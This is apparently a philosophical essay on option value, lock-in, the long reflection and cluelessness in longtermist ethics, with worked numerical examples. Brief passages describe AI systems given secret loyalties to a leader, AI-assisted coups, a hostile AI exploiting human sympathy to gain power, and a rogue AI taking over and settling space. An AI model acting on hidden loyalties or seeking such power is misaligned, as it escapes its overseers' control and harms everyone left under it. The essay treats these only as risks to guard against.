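Now suppose that waiting has side effects that neither acting now nor doing nothing would have, and that their expected value could be anywhere from −8 to 8. The value of waiting then ranges from −6 to 14. If the side effects are at their worst, waiting is worth −6 when p is 0.3, less than the 0 from doing nothing, and −2 when p is 0.7, less than the 4 from acting now. Waiting no longer beats either alternative throughout the range, and neither alternative always beats waiting. Under maximality, all three choices are permissible.

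The ranking fails because the cluelessness is complex. If the side effects were equally likely to be +8 or −8, with reasons as evenly matched as in the case of the old woman, their expected value would be zero and waiting would still be better by at least 2. Even under imprecise credences, waiting remains the best choice as long as the whole range of expected values for its side effects lies above −2.

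Other decision rules give different answers. Comparing midpoints favours waiting with or without the side effects, because its midpoint is 4 in both cases and each alternative's is 0. If we compare the lowest expected values instead, waiting is best before the side effects are included, with 2 against 0 for doing nothing and −4 for acting now. Including them lowers waiting to −6, so doing nothing becomes best. A pessimistic rule can therefore make cluelessness a reason for caution, but being cautious may mean giving up an option instead of paying to keep it.

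A donor who cannot rank today's charities might invest the money and give it away when more is known. This keeps the donor's options open, but the investments will support some industries over others, and the people who eventually control the fund may use it badly. Meanwhile, children who would have received nets will go without them. Some of these effects are large and systematic, so they do not cancel out in expectation merely because the donor can't predict their total. (The calculation also leaves out effects that nobody has thought of.)

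Some ways of keeping options open have smaller side effects than others. Freezing seeds from old varieties of wheat costs little and needs only a cold room. It will change who is born, as every act does, but we have little reason to expect those changes to be good or bad on balance. Postponing a large dam for thirty years could change where people live, how much coal they burn and which politicians win elections. The seed bank's side effects are therefore less likely to outweigh the value of waiting, and the dam's planners would have to study the effects of delay as carefully as those of building it.

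## Keeping humanity's options open, and who would use them

A seed bank keeps options open for later plant breeders. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) applies the same reasoning to humanity's entire future. People may be badly confused about what is valuable and unable even to imagine the best possible outcomes. If so, Bostrom argues, there is "great option value" in preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it.

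Humanity can do this only if it survives, but survival is not enough. Bostrom's term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and also any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. For example, machines without consciousness might replace people, leaving a rich civilisation with nobody to enjoy it. People could also choose badly. Bostrom imagines a reliable genie that will grant humanity whatever future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might pick a future that looked ideal at the time but was in fact terrible.

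Bostrom therefore hopes for a later society with four advantages over the present one:

- It has much better knowledge and judgment, so it can predict what each option would lead to.
- It is much better at cooperating on global problems.
- It has more advanced technology and more resources, so it can do more things.
- Its values have not become corrupted along the way, so it wants to use its power well.

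The order in which people acquire these advantages matters. Suppose someone discovers an easy way for any individual to cause mass destruction, with no defence against it. A large population will always include a few people who would use it, so civilisation could not last unless people had already learned to control such discoveries. Nuclear weapons could have been like this, but the material they need is rare and expensive to make.

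Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket could save fuel by hovering, but it would crash when the fuel ran out. It does better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. A government can put off flooding a valley and leave everything as it is, but waiting may be unsafe for a society with dangerous technology and little control over it.

### The long reflection

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks humanity should reach a safe state and stay in it for a very long time. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects his early descriptions of the idea. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero. Perhaps 10 billion people would then spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable before anyone settled other stars or committed civilisation to a single path. In another interview, he suggested a million years. If civilisation could last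 a billion years, a delay of 10,000 years would take up the same share of its future as seven hours of an eighty-year life.

During this time, MacAskill wants "as little locked in as possible". People would commit only to things that seem good on almost any moval view, such as understanding the world better and cooperating more. They would not tell an AI to work out what is right and then act on its conclusion, because that would hand the decision to the AI. AI systems could offer arguments, but people would judge them. If disagreements remained, people could compromise by devoting different parts of civilisation to different ideals.

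In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then undertake the long reflection, and only then try to achieve its full potential. Before each bold and possibly irreversible act, such as redesigning human biology, humanity should be confident about the broad shape of its aims, though it would not need to have settled every moral question.

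Individual donors can do something similar on a small scale. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that donors could save their money or pay for research into how best to help the far future. Suppose a fund earns 3% a year above inflation for fifty years, but each year there is a 2% chance that theft, confiscation or bad management will destroy it. If the fund survives, $1 million will grow to $4.4 million, but it has only a 36% chance of surviving, so the average is about $1.6 million. Saving is better if a dollar spent in fifty years does more than about 63% as much good as a dollar spent today. Research makes this more likely, but the money will be of little use if somebody has already made the important decisions.

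MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of the waystation, or viatopia, that his Forethought essay recommends. People can often find a good waystation without knowing their destination. A teenager with no career in mind can still get a good education, and lost travellers can climb to higher ground before choosing a direction.

MacAskill contrasts this with what the writer Kevin Kelly calls protopianism, and the philosopher Karl Popper had earlier called piecemeal engineering, which means solving the most urgent problems one at a time without a grand plan. That approach avoids the errors of utopian planners, but MacAskill objects that very capable AI would create many huge problems at once, and people would need a way to decide which to tackle first. They might have to choose, for instance, between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain time to think. The idea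 of a viatopia doesn't settle that choice either, unless someone can say how much each course would help or harm society's ability to steer.

### Lock-in and its paradox

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. In the past, rulers died and their successors changed course, but the paper describes two ways future arrangements could last much longer.

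One relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. An AGI that enforced a constitution could store exact copies of itself in many places and later compare itself with them to check that its goals had not changed. The other is space settlement. The distances between stars may make a star system much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settles one first might keep it indefinitely. Even a short dictatorship could then have permanent effects. A dictator who was secure for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, then use AGI developed during those twenty years to stay in power for good.

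These mechanisms are more speculative than extinction. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that it is clear how extinction would last, while most other attempts to improve the far future depend on guesses about very long causal chains. Efforts to influence the first constitution may make little lasting difference if AGI cannot keep a constitution stable, and efforts to influence the first settlements may make little if star systems are easy to conquer.

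Preventing lock-in may require locking something in. If a society wants every moral view to have a fair hearing, it needs a rule that stops any group from silencing the others, and that rule must be hard to repeal, or the first majority that dislikes it will abolish it. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox. The same tension appears in the essay on viatopia, which recommends keeping a wide variety of futures possible but also making the institutions that do so hard to overturn. Bostrom similarly acknowledges that global surveillance strong enough to stop anyone from misusing a dangerous discovery could also let a repressive regime last forever.

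Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of imposing a permanent tyranny. The chance that one of the next ten generations does so is 40%. A charter that nobody can repeal would reduce the risk to 1% per generation, or about 10% over ten. The charter could turn out to be as bad as a tyranny, but it is still worth adopting if the chance of that is below about one in three.

The risk depends on what the charter contains. A charter that guarantees only elections and free speech lets later people change almost everything else, including the tax system and the treatment of animals, but they would have much less left to decide if it also fixed who owns the stars.

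### Laws that expire

People who have to bind their successors can limit how long the commitment lasts. MacAskill's 2025 essay for Forethought, *How to Make the Future Better*, proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set period, such as 20 years, unless a later generation renews them. If AI made events move much faster, the limit could instead be a certain amount of computing done by AI systems.

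Thomas Jefferson proposed a similar rule in a letter to James Madison. He wrote that the earth belongs to the living, so every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years". He chose 19 years because mortality tables showed that about half of the adults alive when a law passed would be dead by then. Forethought notes that this argument would not apply to a generation that never died. Madison replied that a government that kept expiring would encourage factional fights and might lapse altogether.

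Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, shows that temporary terms can work. Its members began with interim agreements and five years later started negotiating permanent ones, which came into force after another four years. According to Forethought, countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were not final. So a time limit can help people reach an agreement even before they have learned anything new. In an agreement about AI or space, a time limit may be less reassuring if one member could become powerful enough in the meantime to dictate the new terms.

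A review is useful only if the reviewers can tell good laws from bad ones. Suppose a law has a 70% chance of doing 1 unit of good a year and a 30% chance of doing 2 units of harm a year. If it is permanent, its expected value over a century is 10 units. The next table shows what happens if it expires after 20 years and the legislature can renew it for the other 80.

| How the legislature decides | Chance of renewing a good law | Chance of renewing a bad law | Expected value over 100 years |
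|---|---|---|---|
| Usually judges well | 90% | 20% | 42.8 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 6 |
| Serves those who gain from bad laws | 20% | 90% | −30 |

An expiry date is better with the first legislature, but the permanent law is better with the other two. Forethought acknowledges that interest groups could also spend enormous sums on influencing each renewal. MacAskill thinks temporary laws make most sense for questions that nobody is wise enough to decide yet, such as what rights AI systems should have or who should own resources in space.

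### Autocracy, space and the pace of AI

The 2025 essay also suggests ways to postpone events that could force civilisation onto one path. MacAskill warns that many of the suggestions may be mistaken or even harmful.

Preventing autocracy is the most direct way to protect later people's power to choose. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, whose work on AI and coups the essay draws on, describe three dangers. Developers could make AI systems loyal to a leader instead of to institutions, the systems could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect, or a small group could gain sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, cyberattacks or designing weapons. Governments could reduce these dangers by requiring AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and having more than one branch oversee it.

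Democracies might develop AI faster or try to slow their rivals down to stop existing autocracies from dominating the world. That could intensify an arms race, as Forethought recognises. A democracy that won the race might not stay democratic if its rulers no longer needed people to work or fight.

MacAskill worries about who gets to space first. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow all its rivals without a war. Governments could ban large claims in space for now, or agree on limits that apply only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. A new treaty might also require international agreement before anyone claims anything outside the solar system.

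Countries would give up almost nothing by agreeing to such a clause today, because nobody is close to being able to break it. In the formula for when an option is worth keeping, h is tiny and g could be enormous, but p is uncertain because a country that can reach other stars may also be able to ignore the treaty. Existing law is permissive. Since 2015, for example, the United States has allowed its citizens and companies to own and sell what they extract from asteroids and the Moon.

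The most ambitious proposal is to slow down an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI systems improving AI. Slowing it would postpone many irreversible decisions at once, but each country might fear that another would secretly speed up. MacAskill argues that cooperation is easier than it looks, because few leaders would want an economy that doubled every six months, and countries would probably notice and respond if a rival broke an agreement. Inspectors can count new power stations and chip factories much more easily than they can detect improvements in software.

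A country with a large lead could also slow down without falling behind. To persuade its rivals to accept this, it could promise to share the benefits. MacAskill argues that a guaranteed 80% of an enormous gain is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. The two are equal on average, so he assumes, plausibly, that the last fifth of the gain is worth less to a country than the rest. But a single leader with that much power would make autocracy more likely. MacAskill therefore prefers a lead shared by several companies or a coalition of democracies, or a project that includes the whole world. A slowdown would also have large remote effects, both good and bad, so it raises the problem of complex cluelessness.

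### When survival and openness conflict

Bostrom suggests that people who want to help humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb he calls Maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi argue that following it could mean giving up too much to make survival slightly more likely.

In their example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk. It would also reduce moral and cultural diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable. They split the effect of an act into two parts:

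change in expected value = (Pₓ − P₀)K₀ + Pₓ(Kₓ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript x means people carry out the act, and 0 means they don't. If a future without the world government is worth 100, the first part is (1 − 0.99) × 100, or 1, and the second is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. Creating the government therefore lowers expected value by 4, although Maxipok recommends it. The government would be worth creating only if the risk of extinction without it were above 5%.

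The loss is so large because nobody can undo it. Suppose instead that the government has an expiry date, and that later people might dissolve it once the danger has passed, before it has done much harm. If they do so with probability q, the expected loss is 5(1 − q). With a 1% risk of extinction, creating the government is better if q is above 80%.

Maxipok would still be a good guide if almost every possible future were either excellent or nearly worthless, because improving a future in which humanity survived would then achieve little. Bostrom has suggested that many reasonably good civilisations might gradually approach the best course. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. Groups with different values might also divide up the stars, so that some of humanity's resources did great good and others did none.

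A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, replied that most lock-ins with lasting effects would leave the future worth less than 10% of what it could have been. Such lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes, so preventing them is already a priority under Maxipok. If the commenter is right, the two sides will usually recommend the same actions, though they will still disagree about smaller permanent losses, such as the 5% in the example.

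MacAskill and Assadi conclude that people should avoid bad lock-ins and improve any that do occur. Unlike avoiding a lock-in, improving one means choosing for later people. Someone who thinks present values are probably mistaken has much less reason to trust the improvements. MacAskill and Assadi partly address this problem. They recommend wide moral debate beforehand, and they want humble people instead of ideologues to design whatever becomes permanent.

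### Who would hold the options

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider one option that humanity keeps by surviving, which is to decide against settling space if later people discover that it would do more harm than good. To make that decision well, later people would need better values or better judgment than people have today. They would also have to be unselfish enough to forgo the profits, and coordinated enough to stop any single group from going ahead.

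But people who met all these conditions would probably settle space in a fairly good way. Most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not use the option. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that the option is worth fairly little, although they support preventing extinction for other reasons.

They illustrate this with invented numbers. In their example, the correct moral view is equally likely to be mainly about preventing harm or to value creating good things as well. Independently, good and indifferent agents are equally likely to control the future.

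| Value of settling space | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
|---|---|---|
| If preventing harm matters most | −100 | −10 |
| If creating good things also matters | −5 | 100 |

The average is −3.75. If the good agents hold back when settling space would be harmful, the −10 becomes 0 and the average rises to −1.25, so the option is worth 2.5. If the indifferent agents would hold back too, the average would be 25 and the option would be worth 28.75, so more than nine-tenths of its possible value is lost because they wouldn't.

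*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an essay on the EA Forum, applies this objection to futures with suffering on an enormous scale. The suffering would be unlikely to get that bad if the people in such a future were willing and able to stop it. The essay quotes Lukas Gloor's claim that leaving the matter to later philosophers ensures that people act on a morality focused on preventing harm "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed". It also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni's warning that if people settle distant stars before they finish reflecting, the colonies may be too far apart to coordinate.

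These arguments mostly contrast good futures with terrible ones, but some futures fall in between. Suppose later people are about to start a vast, irreversible project that will do 100 units of harm if it is a mistake. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Later society | Chance of this society | Chance that the project is a mistake | Expected harm if nobody can stop it | Chance that people would stop a mistake | Expected harm avoided |
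|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise and united | 30% | 10% | 3 | 90% | 2.7 |
| Well-meaning but divided | 50% | 40% | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Ruled by a tyrant | 20% | 90% | 18 | 0% | 0 |
| All three | 100% | | 41 | | 6.7 |

The ability to stop the project avoids only 6.7 units of expected harm, about a sixth of the total. A planner who assumed that every society would use that ability as well as the wise one would expect it to avoid 36.9 units. The objection is therefore serious, but more than half of the benefit comes from the divided society, which is neither very good nor hopeless.

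People can also use an option badly. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, part of Rozendal (2019), *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, points out that a small group able to end humanity in a terrible future could also end it in a wonderful one. In the example, suppose the project is worth 100 units if it is not a mistake, and the divided society has a 10% chance of wrongly stopping it. That lowers the expected value by 3 units, which cancels most of the 4 units that the option was worth there.

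### What the objection leaves standing

The forum essay is about preventing extinction, not every attempt to keep options open, and a reader asked for a title that made this clear. The objection is much weaker against measures that change who holds the options or how well they can use them. If better institutions raised the divided society's chance of stopping a mistake from 20% to 50%, the harm avoided would almost double, from 6.7 to 12.7.

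Moving ten percentage points of probability from the tyrant to the wise society raises the option's value by only 0.9, but it lowers the expected harm that remains by 8.9. This is mainly because a wise society is less likely to start a harmful project. Most of the case for preventing autocracy therefore does not depend on option value.

Bostrom's own argument is also less vulnerable to the objection that survivors may be unwise. Rozendal rightly raises it against a simpler version, in which preventing extinction preserves people's ability to steer the future well. Bostrom wanted to prevent every kind of existential catastrophe, including the survival of a powerful civilisation that wastes its future, and asked for sound judgment and uncorrupted values as well as power. But nobody knows how to guarantee these.

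The option's value also depends on what people are uncertain about. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, it is worth more if people mainly doubt which moral view is correct and later people will probably be altruistic enough to act on the answer, but little if the main doubt is whether later people will be altruistic at all. Gloor accepts that option value makes preventing extinction considerably, but not overwhelmingly, more important. Later people may discover facts that change which risks matter most, and even a society that had reflected carefully could prevent some harm.

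Another reader of the forum essay asked whose options people would be keeping open. The argument works best for one person who expects to make the later choice, though even that person might become selfish or corrupt. Humanity as a whole may want things that this person considers terrible, such as severe punishment for outsiders or heretics. Someone who is confident that cruelty is wrong gains little by leaving the question to a majority that might vote for cruelty. Uncertainty about most moral questions gives a person more reason to leave them to later people, but only if those people are more likely to get them right.

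### A pause that might never end

Even a wise society might be unable to arrange a long reflection. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021) that irreversible change is ordinary. People's small choices influence each other, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take much more control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Ord wants only as many binding international rules as are needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. Those rules might prevent catastrophes, but they would not stop these gradual changes.

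Hanson also expects people to get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. If 20 groups must all agree to end it, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all do is only 12%. If instead any one of them can end it alone, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any century, the chance that the reflection lasts 1,000 years is only 13%. People would have to choose the rule for ending the reflection before doing the reflecting, and their choice could largely determine whether it ended too soon or never.

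They might not learn much in the meantime either. Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, doubts that people could solve moral philosophy in a vacuum, and asks why they would ever want to stop if they could spend 10,000 years on it. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. People can often judge a way of life more accurately after seeing others try it, and a static society would offer few new examples. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people are currently bad at philosophy and overestimate their ability. Correcting such flaws would take a long time and might not succeed.

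The replies in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* mostly compare the pause with its alternatives. One participant thought that even a permanent long reflection would be better than AI destroying humanity or competition gradually eroding what people value. The participant added that most societies in history changed slowly, so people may be well suited to a static one. Hanson answered that a permanent reflection would be worse than an unrestricted economy of software copies of human brains, which Hanson has described in a book. Another participant argued that people will probably have to decide what to do about AGI within a century or two, long before a reflection lasting many centuries could inform that decision.

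The EA Forum entry *Long reflection* questions whether safety and reflection can be separate stages. To make itself safe, a society has to choose what its rules forbid and who enforces them, and those choices can close off moral options before the reflection starts.

Hanson accepts that society might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to allow more thought about especially important decisions. Examples would be a temporary ban on claiming other star systems or a 20-year law on the rights of AI systems. These would protect far fewer options than a long reflection, but they would not require anyone to stop the rest of society from changing.

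## Option value when some outcomes have never been thought of

When engineers adopted chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators around 1930, they were uncertain whether the gas would leak or poison someone, but they could estimate the chances. Nobody thought of damage to the ozone layer until the 1970s, so the engineers were unaware of that danger and could not estimate its probability.

People can also be unaware of an outcome's details. "Future people care about wild animals" could describe a world that protects wild animals from hunger and disease, or one that fills other planets with starving animals. Someone who thinks only of the general description can't say how good that future would be, even if they are sure it will happen.

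Unawareness rarely matters in everyday choices, such as choosing a birthday present or treating a headache. The philosopher Joe Roussos argued in 2021 that it matters much more for people trying to improve the far future, because they probably haven't thought of the most important effects of their actions. Later writers call unawareness "determinative" when unknown outcomes decide whether an act does more good than harm. For example, a donor might know exactly how a campaign for artificial cooling would affect the climate for a century but have no idea how it would affect wars, new technologies or the risk of extinction after that.

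Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a series of essays in 2025 that leaving such decisions to later people, who will have thought of more outcomes, does not solve the problem, because nobody can tell whether helping those people does more good than harm.

### DiGiovanni's three premises

DiGiovanni (2026) restated the argument in a June post, *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*. The argument concerns impartial altruists, who care equally about the welfare of every sentient being, wherever and whenever it lives. Its premises are roughly as follows.

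1. To justify preferring one act to another on impartial grounds, people need a reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to take account of all the possible consequences, would give it a higher expected value. It isn't enough that the act looks good by some rule of thumb.
2. If people understand the consequences too coarsely, they have no such reason, and the two acts are incomparable. People should not make up a precise figure, and they should not always force themselves to make a best guess.
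3. People understand the total consequences of any two acts that coarsely.

It follows that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one act to another. People can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion, so DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters.

The word "expect" in the first premise is deliberately loose. Someone with exactly as much reason to think the idealised figure would be +5 as −5 can expect it to be zero. DiGiovanni thinks real reasons are rarely so evenly matched, and that people often have no way to weigh them.

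He supports the third premise partly with the history of altruism, in which people have repeatedly discovered considerations that made an apparently good project look harmful. These considerations are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to think of possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss. In everyday life, by contrast, people understand how their acts work and can point to past successes.

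*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares such worries to radical scepticism. If people could believe only what they could prove to a determined sceptic, they would have to give up almost all their beliefs. This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof, but DiGiovanni asks only for a reason to think that the considerations on one side outweigh those on the other.

### An interval instead of a single figure

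DiGiovanni replaces an act's expected value with an interval. An altruist first lists the broad outcomes they have thought of and adds a catch-all for everything else, whereas Kreps's formula gives no weight to a taste that nobody has listed. They then imagine more detailed versions of each outcome, give each version a value, and consider every reasonable way of assigning probabilities to the versions. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest expected value that these assignments produce. Under the rule of maximality, one act is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every assignment.

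His main example is research on keeping AI under human control. In one set of guesses, the research lowers the chance that a rogue AI permanently takes over and settles space by 2 percentage points. It raises the chance of a future under benevolent humans by 1 point, under malevolent humans by 0.1 points, and of futures worth nothing by 0.9 points. The rogue AI's future is worth 0.7 and the malevolent humans' future −0.2. The research raises expected value by 0.0058 if the benevolent humans' future is worth 2, but lowers it by 0.0122 if that future is worth 0.2.

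With these guesses, the research is beneficial if the benevolent humans' future is worth more than 1.42. Someone who thinks it harmful on the second set of figures has to believe that benevolent humans would create less than a third as much value as a rogue AI. Many people would find that unreasonable, so their interval would be narrower. The method does not determine which guesses are reasonable, although the conclusion depends on them.

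### The case against relying on wiser successors

Future people will probably be aware of more possibilities than people today, and may be richer and wiser. Several philosophers therefore recommend building future people's capacity to do good instead of trying to improve the far future directly. DiGiovanni divides these efforts into two groups.

High-footprint strategies change a lot in the world. They include building movements, spreading values, making civilisation wiser and gaining influence over how companies or governments develop AI. Supporters argue that the future will be better if more of the people with power share their goals.

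DiGiovanni objects that "power" covers many things, such as access to advanced AI, influence over armies, bargaining strength and the ability to make one's values permanent. Gaining one kind can have bad effects on the others. Helping the United States win a race to build advanced AI might spread liberal democratic values, but might also make a disaster with uncontrolled AI more likely. A movement that warns about a dangerous technology can also draw attention to how powerful the technology is.

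Low-footprint strategies try to change as little as possible in the meantime. They include saving money, making a few contacts with people who have very similar priorities, and doing research but sharing it selectively. DiGiovanni accepts that these could help later people find better projects, but he gives two examples of how they could go wrong:

- Someone saves money for future good causes instead of spending it on themselves. Other people follow their example, and so fail to fund an urgent project that would have done a great deal of good.
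- Someone spends their free time studying which projects would be good whatever happens, instead of thinking about virtue ethics. This changes which ideas come to mind later, and they choose a worse project than they otherwise would have.

He also argues that more thought might not be clearly better even if it had no side effects. Suppose a donor will later back a risky project unless they stop to think first. The project gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 10 if it fails, and reasonable credences in success run from 0.3 to 0.7, so its expected value is between −4 and 4. If thinking leads the donor to choose a safe project worth 1 instead, the expected value is 3 lower under the most optimistic credence. Maximality therefore doesn't favour thinking first, even though thinking leads to a project that is certain to do good.

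But if thinking also revealed whether the risky project would succeed, thinking would be better under every assignment, just as waiting to learn was better for an irreversible act with the same odds. In both cases, large enough side effects could cancel the advantage.

DiGiovanni argues that people's successors might not repair all the harm they inherit, because some of it will be irreversible by the time anybody knows how to repair it, and because the successors who gain power might not share the altruist's values.

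### How large the side effects have to be

We can test DiGiovanni's first example with invented numbers. Suppose a donor puts $10,000 into a fund for wiser successors. There is a 5% chance that a friend will copy them, and a 10% chance that the friend would otherwise have given the money to an urgent project, so the project has a 0.5% chance of losing $10,000. For this risk to cancel out the benefit of the donor's saving, the project would have to do about 200 times as much good with $10,000 as the fund will. The project might also have been harmful, in which case losing the money would be good.

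The second example works only if research is at least as likely to mislead people as to inform them. That is possible, but anyone who took it seriously would also have to doubt the research that led to the argument about unawareness.

DiGiovanni could accept all this, because the two examples only illustrate the problem. In the comments on *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, he says he worries mainly that any way of building capacity will have large unintended effects on what becomes locked in. If the future could contain a vast number of lives, even a tiny change in the chance of a bad lock-in could outweigh everything the donor intended.

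The intended benefit is similarly small, however. Suppose the fund makes a good lock-in more likely by one chance in a billion, while its unintended effects could change that chance by up to two in a billion in either direction. The total change then ranges from −1 to +3 in a billion, so maximality does not favour saving. If the unintended effects could be no larger than half a chance in a billion, saving would be better throughout the range. Nobody has measured either quantity, so we can't dismiss the unintended effects just because they are tiny by everyday standards.

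It matters more whether we have specific reasons to expect unintended effects in each direction. We clearly do for a movement that lobbies governments about AI. The remote effects of a savings account are more like those of helping the old woman across the road. If so, they cancel out in expectation, and even a small intended benefit is a reason to save.

DiGiovanni rejects this assumption of symmetry. Suppose someone campaigns for the welfare of conscious machines and then learns that a hostile AI could exploit people's sympathy to gain power. This discovery should change what they expect from the considerations they haven't yet thought of, but how much is unclear. A reader, Robi Rahman, replied that if people have information about which way their estimates are biased, they should correct the estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni answered that the information suggests several corrections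 and does not determine which one to make.

This answer is convincing when the information is specific to the act. But a general reminder that surprises happen applies equally to saving and spending, so it gives no reason to expect worse surprises from either. Elias Schmied, another reader, similarly doubted that the proposed dangers of promoting wisdom and cooperation could outweigh the obvious benefits. The objection to leaving matters to successors is therefore strong against high-footprint strategies and much weaker against saving and private research. Savers still need some evidence for their intended benefit, because a fund that nobody can expect to use well has no expected benefit to weigh against its side effects.

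A participant in the *Cluelessness Critiques Week discussion thread* thought that such widespread cluelessness conflicts with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means, such as money and knowledge. If instrumental convergence is true, people can preserve useful options without knowing how their successors will want to use them. But money makes it easier to carry out a plan, which does little good if nobody can tell whether the plan would help.

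### Treating unawareness as ordinary uncertainty

Greaves and MacAskill argued in a 2025 chapter that unawareness is no greater threat to expected value than other kinds of uncertainty. In both cases, people lack information that might have changed their decision, but they can still decide reasonably with what they know. They can give a probability and a value to the catch-all for outcomes nobody has thought of, and include it in the calculation like any other outcome.

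Suppose the outcomes a donor has thought of are worth 10 on average, and the donor has a credence of 0.8 that one of them will happen. The other 0.2 goes to the catch-all, which covers every outcome the donor has not thought of. If the catch-all is worth zero, the donation has an expected value of 8. The expected value is negative only if the catch-all is worth less than −40.

DiGiovanni replies that people can describe the outcomes they are weighing under ordinary uncertainty, but not outcomes that nobody has thought of. Nobody knows whether −40 is a reasonable value for all of these. Greaves and MacAskill are right that people can choose rationally without knowing everything, but their method includes a value for these outcomes in the calculation without explaining how to estimate it.

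Past surprises can help when they come from similar decisions. A regulator considering a new pesticide can look at how often earlier pesticides had unexpected effects and how bad those effects were. There are no comparable records for acts intended to improve the next million years.

The writer Brian Tomasik tries to address this problem by imagining an altruist in 1800 who could not have foreseen computers or nuclear weapons, but might have guessed that peace, wisdom and philosophical reflection were worth promoting. Those still look like good choices 200 years later, so perhaps they are also good choices for altruists today. DiGiovanni considers this weak evidence, because the next two centuries still depended mostly on human biology and economics, whereas the far future may not. He adds that the record looks worse if the suffering of farmed animals counts, since the stable and prosperous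 societies that peace made possible also built factory farms.

### Bracketing

Kollin and colleagues proposed another response in 2025, called bracketing, in which people set aside the effects they are clueless about and choose based on the rest. The effects they set aside provide no reason to prefer either act, but people do not assume that these effects add up to zero.

Suppose a donor can spend $900,000 on bednets or put it into a fund for wiser successors. The nets will save 200 lives soon, and their remote effects could be worth anything from −1,000 to +1,000 lives. The fund will have no effect soon, and its remote effects could be worth anything from −700 to +1,300 lives. Maximality does not rank the two options if some reasonable assignments favour the nets and others favour the fund. Bracketing favours the nets, because the only difference the donor can judge is the 200 lives.

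Bracketing can therefore count against preserving options, but only when the benefits are too remote to judge. The value of keeping a valley wild for thirty years, or of freezing old varieties of wheat, would still count if planners had a fair idea of what people might learn in the meantime and how they might use it. Bracketing would exclude most of the value of a long reflection, since it depends on what people might do over millions of years.

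DiGiovanni's main objection is that people can divide up effects in more than one way. A donor who says that the nets save children and that everything else is unclear has a reason to donate. But the donor could just as well say that the nets slightly reduce the chance of one particular wonderful future, perhaps by raising the risk of extinction, and that everything else is unclear, which would be a reason not to donate.

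One way to avoid this choice is to consider each person's interests separately. A child who needs a net has a clear interest in getting one, while for most people in the far future it is unclear whether the donation is good or bad. This makes the division less arbitrary, because altruists already care about individual people. DiGiovanni has some sympathy with this version, but he suspects that the nets would be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, which would bring the problem back.

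### A coin toss between two gambles

*Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Tremlett and Aldred, June 2026) invited essays in reply to DiGiovanni, with $7,000 in prizes and up to $50,000 more for a solution or a decisive critique. The competition drew 76 entries, and selected essays appeared in August during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who helped develop bracketing. They awarded the ordinary prizes but not the large one, because the essays had not significantly changed their minds.

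The winning essay, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, accepts imprecise credences but argues that DiGiovanni's conclusion does not follow from his premises. In its example, someone is so clueless about a statement X that their credences in it range from below 0.01 to above 0.99. They can choose a gamble that saves 100 lives if X is true, a gamble that saves 100 lives if X is false, or an option that saves one life for certain. They can also toss a coin to choose between the two gambles.

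| Choice | Expected lives saved if the credence in X is 0.005 | If it is 0.5 | If it is 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 if X is true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 if X is false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save one for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin between the gambles | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The coin toss beats saving one life under every assignment, although neither gamble does. So even a clueless person can be justified in preferring one act to another. The essay generalises this with a known theorem: under standard assumptions, if no assignment makes an act the best available, some random mixture of other acts is better under every assignment.

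The essay recommends choosing an act that is the single best option under at least one assignment of probabilities. In practice, this means picking a reasonable set of probabilities and maximising expected value, which is close to what altruists did before anyone worried about unawareness.

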